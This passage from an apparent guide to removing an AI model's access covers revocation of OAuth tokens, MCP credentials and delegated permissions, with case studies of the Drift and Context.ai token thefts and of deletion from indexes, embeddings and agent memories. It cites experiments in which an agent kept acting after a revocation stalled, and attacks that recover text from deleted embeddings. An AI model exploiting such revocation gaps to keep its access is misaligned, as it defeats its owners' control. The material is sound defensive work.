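In Zhu and Wang's notation, the fourth case is {*A*}, {*B*} and the last is {*A*, *B*}. If a list recorded only "uses *A* and *B*", the company could not tell these cases apart and would either end jobs it should have kept or let some continue without proper permission.

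### What the 17 tests show

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as expected. Seven of them compare ways of stopping a change that a worker has already scheduled:

| Action taken | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Change accepted in both |
| Authority retired, no fence | 1 | Change accepted |
| Authority retired and fence installed | 2 | Change rejected in both |
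| The same, after a restart or with a process that held old data | 2 | Change rejected in both |

The worker schedules the change before anyone intervenes, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the rejections. The other ten cases cover matters such as missing evidence, unfinished messages and changes of owner.

This is good evidence that the rules can work as software, but it provides very little evidence of how often they would fail in a real company. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected results, everything ran locally, and the "changes" were harmless records that involved no real mail service or courier. Even if the 17 cases had been a random sample of real disconnections, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16% (at 95% confidence).

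A separate program checked the logs and rejected all 44 that the team had deliberately falsified, so the verdicts don't depend on the main program alone. The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete and that their reports are truthful. If the invented company left a webhook off the list, the proof wouldn't cover that webhook.

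### Services that nobody can certify

Some services give too little information for any procedure to work. For example, a text-message service might accept a request, reply "OK" and offer nothing else. The company then can't check the message's status, block it or rely on an expiry time.

After replying "OK", the service may have dropped the message, or it may still send it in an hour. The company sees the same reply in both cases, so any rule that counts the work as finished in the first case will wrongly count it as finished in the second. Waiting a day doesn't help, because the service might send the message the day after. A rule that is never wrong can therefore never count the work as finished, and the only safe verdict is "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang prove the general version of this result.

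A reliable status query, a fence or a guaranteed expiry could each settle the question for this message. Without any of them, the company can reduce the problem by holding messages in its own outbox until the last moment, so that few are inside the service at any time. It can also ask the supplier for written confirmation, which is reliable only if the supplier's records are accurate. Few commercial services probably offer everything required for a quiescent verdict, so an ordinary company should expect some channels to stay indeterminate and mark them that way on its list.

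### The order of the remaining steps

After the work stops, some of the clean-up may still depend on the integration's credentials. A service may let only the application that created a webhook delete it, and cancelling a reservation may need the access used to make it, as with the hotel booking earlier. If the company revokes every credential immediately, it may have to ask each provider for help.

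The fence makes waiting possible if it can distinguish clean-up from old work. Ideally, the company issues a new, short-lived credential that can only list and delete webhooks, and the fence blocks everything authorized earlier. Many services don't offer such a narrow permission, so an administrator can instead shut down the assistant and use its existing key to do the clean-up by hand.

| | Orderly exit | Emergency |
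|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block new tasks and pause the 3 scheduled jobs | Revoke all 42 permissions and sign out the 2 browsers |
| 2 | Fence the services and cancel running tasks | Block new tasks, fence the services and cancel whatever is still running |
| 3 | Account for queued messages, subtasks and reservations | Do the same, from the services' own logs |
| 4 | Delete the 6 webhooks and 3 jobs, and cancel unwanted reservations | Do the same with the owner's own credentials |
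| 5 | Revoke the credentials and confirm that they no longer work | Confirm that the old credentials no longer work |
| 6 | Delete the copies, restore the earlier state and test the result | Do the same |

Before step 6, somebody should export any old values in the assistant's logs. Otherwise the company could delete the only record of a customer's previous address.

An emergency exit makes sense when someone has stolen a credential, or when the assistant keeps making harmful changes and the company can't fence it quickly. Let *r* be the expected loss per minute while the assistant still has access, *m* the number of extra minutes that an orderly exit would leave it able to act, and *C* the extra cost of cleaning up without its credentials. Revoking first is cheaper when:

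*rm* > *C*

Suppose the assistant is corrupting ten customer records a minute. By the earlier figures, a wrong address that the company can try to undo costs about $15 on average, so *r* is roughly $150 a minute. If an orderly exit takes 40 minutes with the assistant unrestrained, the loss is about $6,000. Revoking access first might add $600 of manual work, so it is clearly better. But if the company can fence the database in two minutes, the loss falls to about $300 and the orderly exit is cheaper. With a stolen credential, the main danger is that somebody copies data, which a fence that blocks only changes doesn't prevent, so the company should revoke access first.

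Airlock treats holds as temporary and revocations as permanent. When the company is unsure whether anything is wrong, a hold is the better response because the company can lift it if the assistant turns out to be working properly.

Revoking the assistant's access first doesn't remove the need for the other steps, because the courier may already have accepted the booking and the webhooks may keep sending customer details to the supplier. The company needs its own administrator account at each service, independent of the assistant, and somebody should check beforehand that this account can delete webhooks, cancel jobs and edit records. If only the assistant's account can see a reservation, the company will need the booking reference from the log and a person at the provider who can cancel it.

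## Revoking access and confirming it

Once the assistant's work has stopped and its webhooks and jobs are gone, the invented company can withdraw the 42 permissions and sign out the two browsers. An authorization server can record a revocation immediately, but the services have to refuse the assistant's requests, and some may keep accepting an old credential for an hour or more.

### The revocation request

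Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way for an application to cancel its own tokens. The standard, also known as RFC 7009, works like this:

1. The application identifies itself and sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address.
2. The server checks that this application is the one that received the token. If not, it refuses the request.
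3. The server cancels the token. Depending on its policy, it may also cancel related tokens and the grant behind them.
4. The server replies with the code 200, for success.

The revocation request has to come from the application, so the company can't send it on the assistant's behalf. The company can ask the supplier to send it, but shouldn't depend on that. The owner of an account can also revoke a grant directly, usually from the service's settings page.

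Whether the assistant loses access can depend on which token the application asks the server to cancel. The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. When a server that can do both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. A server that cancels an access token doesn't have to cancel the refresh token, and if the refresh token still works, the assistant can use it to get a new access token within seconds.

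The success code also doesn't confirm that access was revoked. The server returns 200 even for an invalid token, on the reasoning that nobody can use such a token anyway. If the supplier's script garbles all 40 employees' tokens, it will receive a success code for each one, but all the grants will still work.

### How long an access token keeps working

Some access tokens are only reference numbers. The service looks up each one with the authorization server, so a cancellation takes effect at the next lookup. Other tokens are self-contained: they include the permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature, so a service can check them without contacting the authorization server. As API Evangelist (2026) points out, the signature proves that a trusted issuer produced the token's contents, but not that the issuer still wants them honoured. Unless the service receives newer information from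 another source, it will accept the token until the expiry time.

If the assistant makes *r* calls a minute and a service can take *t* minutes to stop accepting its token, the company should allow for up to *rt* further calls. At 30 calls a minute:

| How the service checks the credential | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | Almost none | Almost none |
| Asks the issuer, but reuses each answer for 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 60 |
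| Checks only the signature of a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 150 |
| Checks only the signature of a 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Checks only the signature of a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 1,800 |

The table shows worst cases, in which somebody revokes access just after the service has received a fresh token or answer. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average for the 60-minute token is 900 calls, which is still more than twice the number of records the assistant changed in 90 days. These figures apply only if the refresh token no longer works. If it still works, the service can keep getting new access tokens and make calls indefinitely.

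A 5-minute token needs twelve renewals an hour instead of one, and a ten-minute outage of the authorization server would cut off every integration that relies on it. Checking each token with the issuer delays every call. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider that delay acceptable in most cases, because a token that services check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. The invented company can't change how Google or its database supplier checks tokens. It can ask them how long a token can last, then wait that long before it restores any records, or it can use a fence where it controls the service.

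### What MCP requires

According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, though it doesn't specify a lifetime. They must also rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are applications that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's own computer. Each refresh token then works only once before the server replaces it, so an old copy soon becomes useless.

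A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must answer an invalid or expired token with a 401 error. But neither the protocol's security page nor its main authorization page mentions revocation, and the revocation standard isn't on the list of standards that the protocol builds on. A server could apparently follow both pages and keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The omission is a little odd because the July 2026 version does explain how clients can request refresh tokens, which let an agent keep its access. The Agentic AI Foundation connects that change with long-running tasks.

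The protocol also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token on to the service behind it. The MCP server for the customer database therefore has its own credential for the database, which still works after the invented company revokes the assistant's token for the server. The company can keep that credential if other programs use the server, but should cancel it too if only the assistant did.

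### API keys and browser sessions

The assistant's key to the customer database is simpler to revoke, because it probably has no expiry date or refresh token, but somebody has to delete it. If a reporting script shares the key, the company should create a new key and move the script to it before deleting the old one.

Closing the window doesn't end the session in the two signed-in browsers. Signing out on one computer may leave sessions on other devices open, so the two employees need the option that ends every session. Changing a password does this on some services but not others.

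### Removing the connector and revoking the grant

An assistant usually has a page where users can remove a connector, and the connected service may have another where they can revoke the assistant's grant. Removing the connector stops the assistant from using the service, while revoking the grant makes the service stop accepting the assistant's credentials.

Suppliers give conflicting advice on whether removing a connector from the AI tool is enough to revoke access. Sitebulb, which makes software for auditing websites, tells customers to remove its connector in Claude or ChatGPT and calls this "the complete revocation path". Rentman, which makes software for equipment rental companies, warns that removing its connector in the AI tool only ends access from that side. It tells customers to also open the relevant user role in Rentman and untick "Access for AI assistant via MCP".

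Sitebulb and Rentman could each be right about their own product. If Claude cancels its Sitebulb token when a user removes the connector, or deletes the only copy, nothing more is necessary. But the user can't see whether either has happened. Sitebulb suggests checking by asking the assistant to list the user's projects. A failure shows only that the assistant no longer has the tool. Somebody who copied the token earlier might still be able to use it. Rentman's advice is therefore safer, though a leftover Sitebulb token couldn't change anything because the connector can only read data.

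Rentman also distinguishes between two buttons in the AI tool. "Disconnect" keeps the saved authentication, so the user can reconnect with one click, while "Delete" wipes the tokens and is the better choice for a company that wants to leave for good. Judging by its name, the setting in Rentman covers every AI assistant and everyone with that role, so a company might accidentally cut off a second assistant it wants to keep.

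If the IT manager revokes the grant at the service before removing the connector, an employee can test the revocation by asking the assistant to read a test file and checking whether the service refuses. Once the connector is gone, the company no longer has an easy way to present the old credential. The assistant may respond to the refusal by offering to reconnect, so the IT manager should block the app before the test.

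### How services learn about a revocation

A revocation often has to reach services that don't share a database with the authorization server. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending them signed messages about security events. The sender can push each message or the receivers can poll for new ones, and the receivers acknowledge messages either way. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025, and a presentation at the open-source software conference FOSDEM lists Apple, Disney and SailPoint among the adopters.

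The main message for revocation is "session revoked". *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines it as a message that identifies the session, which can be specified by a combination such as one user on one device. The message can also give the time of the revocation, the reason, and whether an administrator, a user, a policy or the system triggered it. In the specification's first example, the sender issues the message 168 seconds after the revocation. The times are only illustrative, but an assistant making 30 calls a minute could make 84 calls in that gap.

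*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for an outside party, such as a company's sign-in provider, to ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke the user's refresh tokens, should revoke the access tokens if it can, and must make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. It replies with the code 204 to show that revocation has begun. A server that supports Shared Signals can choose to send a "session revoked" message later to confirm that it has finished.

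The proposal suits cases where an employee has left or somebody has broken into an account. It is too broad for removing one assistant, because the user would lose every other app as well. It also covers a user's tokens, so it wouldn't revoke the invented company's database key, which doesn't belong to a user. It is still one person's proposal, and Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing as a standard.

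### From the issuer's record to the prevented change

All these replies and acknowledgements describe progress in delivering a revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. A gateway here is a program that checks an agent's tool calls and allows or refuses them.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
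| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in a lasting queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the permission and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | No change has got past any gateway during a set observation period |

For a permission *e*, a set of gateways *G*(*e*) and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete when:

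C0(*e*) and, for every *g* in *G*(*e*), C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

The rule omits C1 to C3 because they can look the same whether the revocation works or fails, like the text-message service's "OK" in the earlier example. If a connection breaks after the receiver has stored the message, one gateway may keep accepting the assistant's calls, and anyone who checks only the first four stages will miss this.

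Liu and Zhang's team deliberately caused this failure on 16 cloud machines. Eight of the machines were gateways, and two receivers each had to pass revocations on to four of them. Keycloak, a widely used open-source sign-in server, sent each receiver a "session revoked" message. The team then blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways.

In every round, the second receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways did not receive it. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 (49.78%) went to these gateways, which let them all through, and each call created a file or a database row. The first receiver's gateways refused the other 113. No calls got through when delivery was normal or after the team repaired the connection. The result was identical in 30 rounds on one set of machines and 30 on another.

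The 49.78% figure reflects the experiment's layout, in which the team cut off four of the eight gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. If the team had cut off two, about a quarter of the calls would have gone through. The experiment shows how many calls a failure can let through while the delivery records look perfect.

A second test used a live agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, which could react to refusals. The team revoked its access just after its first tool call:

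| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

When the gateways refused, the agent gave up after about two calls on average. It completed only 4 of 60 tasks across the whole test, so the counts could be very different for a stronger model. The contrast between zero and 145 is more reliable.

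Polling can't recover a missed pushed message once the receiver has acknowledged it, because the sender then treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that a repair has to start from a missing gateway receipt or from a record that the gateways can read themselves.

### What a customer can check

The invented company can't collect receipts from Google's internal servers. It can send test requests with the old credential, as its channel list requires, but a single refusal may come from just one of many gateways. If a fraction *f* of them are out of date and each request goes to a random one, the chance that *n* tests all meet a refusal is:

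(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If half the gateways are out of date, five tests would miss the problem only about 3% of the time. If one in eight is out of date, five tests would miss it 51% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 23 tests. These figures are optimistic, because a service may send every request from the same account to the same gateway. The company should spread its tests over several accounts and repeat them after the longest token lifetime has passed. It should also check the service's log for calls accepted after the revocation, which would show a failure even if every test passed.

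### Cutting one link in a chain of agents

The assistant may have passed some of its authority to other agents. Suppose that the invented company has a sales assistant and a support assistant. Both can give work to a scheduling agent, which uses an outside courier's agent to book vans. The permissions form a small graph:

- company → sales assistant
- company → support assistant
- sales assistant → scheduler
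- support assistant → scheduler
- scheduler → courier's agent

The company now withdraws the sales assistant's right to use the scheduler. Many systems would cancel everything below that link, including the scheduler and the courier's agent, so the support team would lose a service it still has permission to use.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule. Let *G* be the graph, *e* the link to be cut, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that somebody can get to from the company by following the arrows. The agents that should lose their authority are:

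reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without". The rule selects everyone who had authority before the link was cut, except those who still have it afterwards. An agent loses authority only if every path from the company to that agent went through that link.

| Link cut | Agents that lose authority under VERA | Agents lost if everything below the link goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant → scheduler | None | Scheduler, courier's agent |
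| Company → sales assistant | Sales assistant | Sales assistant, scheduler, courier's agent |
| Scheduler → courier's agent | Courier's agent | Courier's agent |
| Both links into the scheduler | Scheduler, courier's agent | Scheduler, courier's agent |

The last row is easy to program incorrectly. Cutting only one of the two links into the scheduler removes nobody's access, so a system that calculates the effect of each cut separately and combines the results will revoke nothing. It has to remove both links first and then apply the rule once.

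The opposite error is to revoke too little. If the company cuts both links but its software searches only the company's own records, it will find the scheduler and miss the courier's agent, which belongs to somebody else. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a method in which each sub-agent's token carries the chain of permissions behind it. A booking service follows the chain back to the user's original permission, finds that it has been withdrawn, and refuses the request. The company then doesn't need a list of sub-agents, but every service has to check the chain.

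Shared agents seem common enough for the difference to matter. Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph. Of these, 13 contained an agent with more than one source of authority, and 8 shared an agent across organizations. The team selected the workflows, so this isn't a survey of real companies.

VERA's rule assumes that any one path is enough to keep authority. If the scheduler needs permission from both teams, the company needs a different rule, under which cutting either link stops the scheduler. The support team's continued access also doesn't by itself allow the scheduler to finish the sales team's old jobs, for the reasons given earlier about a worker with two owners. The rule only identifies who should lose authority, and the revocation still has to reach them and get through all six stages.

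### Permissions that end with each subtask

A company will have less to revoke on day 90 if it ends permissions as soon as the assistant has finished with them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. In one example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program starts with access to one source file and its tests. When the agent finds that it must also edit a second file, it requests access, and PORTICO grants it because the rules written for the task allow that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the access. If the agent later tries to use the old permission, PORTICO refuses before anything changes.

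Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions did equally well on the tasks. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all 10. In a separate test of 6 forbidden late writes, PORTICO blocked all of them and the other version blocked none.

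The samples are tiny, and we should expect a program built to reject expired permissions to reject them. The more useful result is that ending permissions early didn't reduce task success. Somebody still has to write PORTICO's rules for each task, and it can control only the tools that go through it. Santos-Grueiro also notes that if an agent makes several calls at once, the software must check the permission again immediately before each change, which is the same race condition that a Stop button has.

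Similarly, the invented company might give its office assistant permission to export customer records for a quarterly report, then withdraw it when the report is finished. The assistant would probably need that permission only once in 90 days, for less than an hour.

### Drift, August 2025

Two cases show what happens when a revocation misses some of the tokens. Drift is a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, and customers connected it to services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace. Attackers got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, so they didn't need anybody's password.

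According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft said at the time that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

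That turned out to be wrong. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for an integration called Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Since the tokens still needed revoking, the first revocation probably hadn't covered them, leaving them valid for about eight more days. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

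The company's first response focused on the service where the theft was discovered. But the tokens were all stored in one place, so a thief who could take one kind could probably take the rest. Larsen and colleagues eventually advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Revoking Drift's tokens also couldn't protect the other credentials the attackers had found. They had searched the exported records for passwords, cloud keys and access tokens, because people paste these into support cases. Google advised customers to search for these secrets and replace them. If the invented company suspects a theft, it should assume that some of the 12,000 files its assistant has indexed contain a working password.

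### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

In June 2025, the startup Context.ai released an AI Office Suite that let agents act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself wasn't a customer. Context.ai reported this in its *Security Incident Response Statement*, published on April 19, 2026.

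According to the statement, an attacker broke into the product's cloud environment, probably took some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one of them to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and read customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys for other services.

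Accounts differ on whether Context.ai had already withdrawn the product when the theft happened. Arcade (2026) and PebbleFlow, two software vendors, both call the Office Suite "deprecated" when describing the break-in, which suggests that the attacker found tokens left over from a discontinued product. Context.ai says that it detected the intrusion in March 2026 and then closed the cloud environment "to fully deprecate the consumer product", and that the theft came before the closure. Arcade also places the shutdown of the servers and the OAuth app after the incident. The other dates fit this order. Trend Micro puts the token theft at around March, and Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes a security executive who dates the removal of Context.ai's Chrome extension to March 27.

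So the attacker took the tokens before Context.ai finished withdrawing the product. The word "fully" suggests that Context.ai may have begun winding the product down earlier, but the servers were still running and held tokens.

Closing those servers didn't cancel the tokens, because Google accepted them and a stolen copy would work without Context.ai's machines. Context.ai said it learned of the probable token theft only in April, partly from information Vercel provided. If it had revoked every user's tokens when it closed the product in March, any stolen refresh token would have stopped working then. Whether that would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker used the token, and neither company's statement gives that date.

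A supplier that shuts down a product should revoke the product's tokens while it still has a list of them, before it switches off the servers. Customers shouldn't count on this, and can revoke the grant at their own end on the day they hear about the closure.

Vercel gave its own customers similar advice about the settings that the attacker had read. Customers had to replace the passwords and keys stored there before deleting a project or an account, because these might still open other systems after the deletion. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16, 180 days after disclosing it.

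## Deleting the copies

The assistant can't read anything new, but the copies it made over 90 days remain. One of the invented company's 12,000 indexed files is a customer contract containing the name and mobile number of the customer's buyer, and an 18% discount that other customers shouldn't learn about. The contract could now exist in ten other places, including an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text and lets software find passages with a similar meaning.

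| Copy | What deletes it | How long it takes | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, a temporary copy that speeds up repeated requests | Its timer runs out, or somebody clears it | Usually minutes to days | Temporary files on an employee's computer |
| Search index | Deleting the index, or syncing it after the file has gone | Minutes to weeks | The whole index, if the deletion fails |
| Embedding | Removing it and rebuilding the index | Until the next rebuild, if there is one | The numbers, marked as deleted but still on the disk |
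| Conversation that quotes the contract | Deleting the chat | Up to 30 days at OpenAI, with exceptions | Chats that the supplier has already separated from the account |
| Agent memory, such as "this customer gets 18% off" | Deleting that memory | Soon for the assistant, later on the disk | Other memories that the assistant wrote from it |
| Summary of the month's contracts | Deleting or rewriting it | The same | The discount, in a later summary |
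| Log of tool calls | The supplier's schedule | Whatever the supplier's terms allow | The contract's text, in a recorded result |
| Backup | It expires, or somebody destroys its key | Often weeks or months | Everything, until then |
| Training data | Removing the contract before the next training run | Until the next model | Whatever existing models have learned |
| Subcontractor's store | The supplier passes on the request | Whatever the subcontract allows | Copies the subcontractor has sent elsewhere |

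Some copies are on the company's own computers. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, the app can store chat titles on the Mac, and ChatGPT may save an attached file outside the chat as well. An employee who deletes the chat should check that the file has been deleted too.

### What disconnecting deletes

Mistral's live connectors, such as the one for Gmail, have no index to delete. For indexed connectors, Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* explains that the result depends on who disconnects. An employee who disconnects loses access, but the index stays because colleagues may still need it. Even if all 40 employees disconnected, the index of 12,000 files would remain. Mistral schedules the index for deletion only when an administrator disconnects.

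While an indexed connector is running, deleting a file at the source also removes it from the index. Mistral's *Do you store my Connectors data on your servers?* says this typically takes 10 minutes, and Microsoft gives a limit of 30 days for its own systems. But deletions reach the index through syncing, so if a file is deleted from Google Drive after syncing has stopped, the copy may stay in the index.

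The companies that supply connections to other software also differ:

- **Hyperspell**, which provides memory for AI apps, combines the two jobs. In Hyperspell's *Revoke connection*, one request revokes access and deletes the user's stored data. The reply, "202 Accepted", arrives immediately, but the deletion runs in the background because one Gmail account can produce hundreds of thousands of pieces of text. The reply therefore doesn't confirm that anything has gone.
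- **Airbyte** copies data from one system to another. According to an undated forum answer in Airbyte's *Data Deletion After Deleting Connection*, deleting a connection stops the copying and leaves the copied data where it is.
- **Nylas** connects apps to mail and calendars. When a customer deletes a user's grant, Nylas ends access at once and permanently deletes the records after a grace period. It doesn't guarantee the length of that period, so a customer with a legal deadline has to contact support.

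The large assistants mostly treat disconnecting and deleting as separate requests. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) both describe retrieved data that outlasts the connection:

| Connection | What disconnecting deletes | What somebody still has to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Apps in ChatGPT | None of the content ChatGPT has saved | Chats, saved files and memories, each separately |
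| Google connectors in Claude | The stored tokens | Every chat that contains retrieved data |
| Connected apps in Gemini | Nothing from the user's saved activity | The activity, which otherwise lasts 18 months by default |
| Mistral's live connectors | Nothing, as there is no index | Chats that quote the data |
| Mistral's indexed connectors, when an administrator disconnects | The index | Chats that quote the data |

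If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their activity. Work accounts may have different terms.

OpenAI announced on October 16 that it had retired the indexing that administrators could set up (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026). Individual users can't set it up either, according to *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what happened to existing indexes, so a company that had one should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it has deleted the index.

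Disconnecting an account can delete a user's conversations in one product but not in another from the same supplier. Under Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its earlier Slack app, users deleted their conversations by disconnecting their accounts, and Anthropic removed the conversations within 30 days. In the newer Claude Tag, direct-message transcripts remain after a member clicks Disconnect in Slack. To delete them, the company has to disconnect the whole workspace or uninstall the app. Letting the plan lapse does not by itself delete any data.

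Anthropic's audit log records when a workspace is disconnected but not when the app is uninstalled from Slack, so disconnecting through Claude's settings leaves better evidence. Neither method removes the original Slack messages or files on the company's own machines, and copies can remain in backups for a limited period that Anthropic doesn't specify.

An administrator also has to check that a deletion worked. Microsoft's *Monitor your connections* lists a "Delete Failed" status, which means that the data may still be in the index and Microsoft's software may still be collecting more. Pausing a connection instead of deleting it leaves its data searchable. These points apply to what Microsoft's *Connectors overview* calls synced connectors, not to federated connectors, which fetch data live and create no index.

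Deletion can be slow even when it succeeds. If a company sets Microsoft's Copilot to delete messages after one day, permanent deletion can take 16 days. After a message expires, it can wait up to 7 days for a scheduled job to move it to a hidden folder. It stays there for at least 1 day, then can wait up to 7 more for the job to run again and permanently delete it. Microsoft warns that users can't tell from what they see in Copilot whether a message still exists.

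### Embeddings marked as deleted

Many vector databases, which store embeddings, link each entry to others with similar numbers, and searches follow these links. Removing an entry would break some of the links, so the database often marks the entry as deleted and hides it from searches but leaves its numbers on the disk.

In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB stopped returning those 500, but all of them were still in its index file. The type of index they tested in FAISS, another widely used tool, has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third product, Weaviate, but its storage grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletions, which suggests but doesn't prove that the entries were still there.

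Software can partly recover the text behind an embedding by guessing a passage, computing the guess's embedding and correcting the guess until the two sets of numbers are close. In a test on 98 deleted biographies of living people, the software recovered about a quarter of the names and 46% of the places. A stricter test used 50 deleted records containing names or other details that appeared nowhere else in the index, and the software recovered such details from 9 of them. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the risk depends heavily on the type of text. An attacker also needs access to the raw files, which an old backup can provide.

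The remedy is to rebuild the index without the deleted entries. The hypothetical company wants the entire index gone, so it should ask the supplier to delete the index file instead of marking 12,000 entries one at a time. If it only wanted to remove the discount from the contract, the supplier would have to edit the text and recompute the embedding. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) includes the mistake of editing the text without recomputing the embedding among the deletion methods it compares.

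### Memories written from other memories

Suppose the assistant reads the contract and saves the memory "this customer gets 18% off". On Friday it uses that memory in a weekly sales summary, and a month later it uses the summary in a profile of the customer. Deleting the contract and the first memory leaves the discount in the summary and the profile. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes the same problem in chats, where later replies can repeat or paraphrase a message the user has deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for this problem by giving an agent invented secrets, letting it build up a memory and then deleting the original record.

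To find the descendants, software needs a record of what each memory came from. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two rules for keeping this record. The first records every item in the model's context when it wrote the memory. The second records only the three items most similar to the memory. The first will list many items the model didn't use, but the second can miss the item the discount came from. If the invented company's supplier keeps no such record, the safe course is to delete every memory and summary written since the assistant first read the contract.

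Memory software can also make a new copy of a memory when deleting it. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory tool, and found that deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table.

Even a perfect record of descendants doesn't catch everything. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in several memory systems:

| What the test deleted | Facts still recoverable |
|---|---|
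| Nothing | 94–100% |
| The message that disclosed the fact, and everything derived from it | 85–99% |
| Further related items, which a search found | 48–86% |
| Further related items, which a language model chose from 20 candidates | 39–76% |

After the first deletion, other messages still contained indirect evidence of the deleted facts. The assistant answered fewer questions correctly, so a user might have wrongly concluded that the deletion had worked. One of the systems stored only raw messages, without summaries, and 59–62% of the facts remained recoverable from it after the search-based clean-up. At the invented company, an email that mentions "your usual 18%" would also leave the fact recoverable. A company that wants to remove a fact has to look for the fact itself, including in material unconnected to the original file.

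*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that evidence on repairing an agent's memories after a source turns out to be bad or is withdrawn "remains sparse".

### Destroying the key

Key destruction saves the supplier from opening every old backup to remove one contract. The supplier encrypts each item with a different key and stores the keys separately. When it destroys the contract's key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups it can't easily reach.

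One key per item doesn't protect against the summary, which has its own key. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, solves this by calculating a summary's key from the keys of everything the model read to write it. For a summary of the contract and one email, the key is:

*k*(summary) = *H*(*k*(contract), *k*(email), *F*(*S*, *t*))

*S* is a master secret, *t* is a label for the summary, *F* turns *S* and *t* into a key, and *H* combines all three keys into one. Without the contract's key, nobody can calculate the summary's key or the key of any profile based on the summary, but the email remains readable. Linera can therefore make the summary unreadable without finding it.

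The contract's own key also comes from *F* and *S*, so Linera needs a way to delete one key while keeping the others. It arranges the keys in a tree. From any point in the tree, software can calculate the keys below but not those above. In a tree with four items, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, Linera deletes the key for 01 by discarding the key at the top and keeping only the key for 00 and the key for the branch that leads to 10 and 11. It can still calculate the other three items' keys, but nobody can calculate the key for 01. The real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 keys, or about 1.3 KB.

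Ameur and colleagues tested this on ten long conversations containing 71 secrets. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, and the attacker was assumed to have every stored file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 with one key per item, and none with Linera.

The cost is that Linera also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model happened to see the secret while writing them. If a company forgets a random fraction *p* of its items, a memory written from *f* items survives with probability:

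(1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

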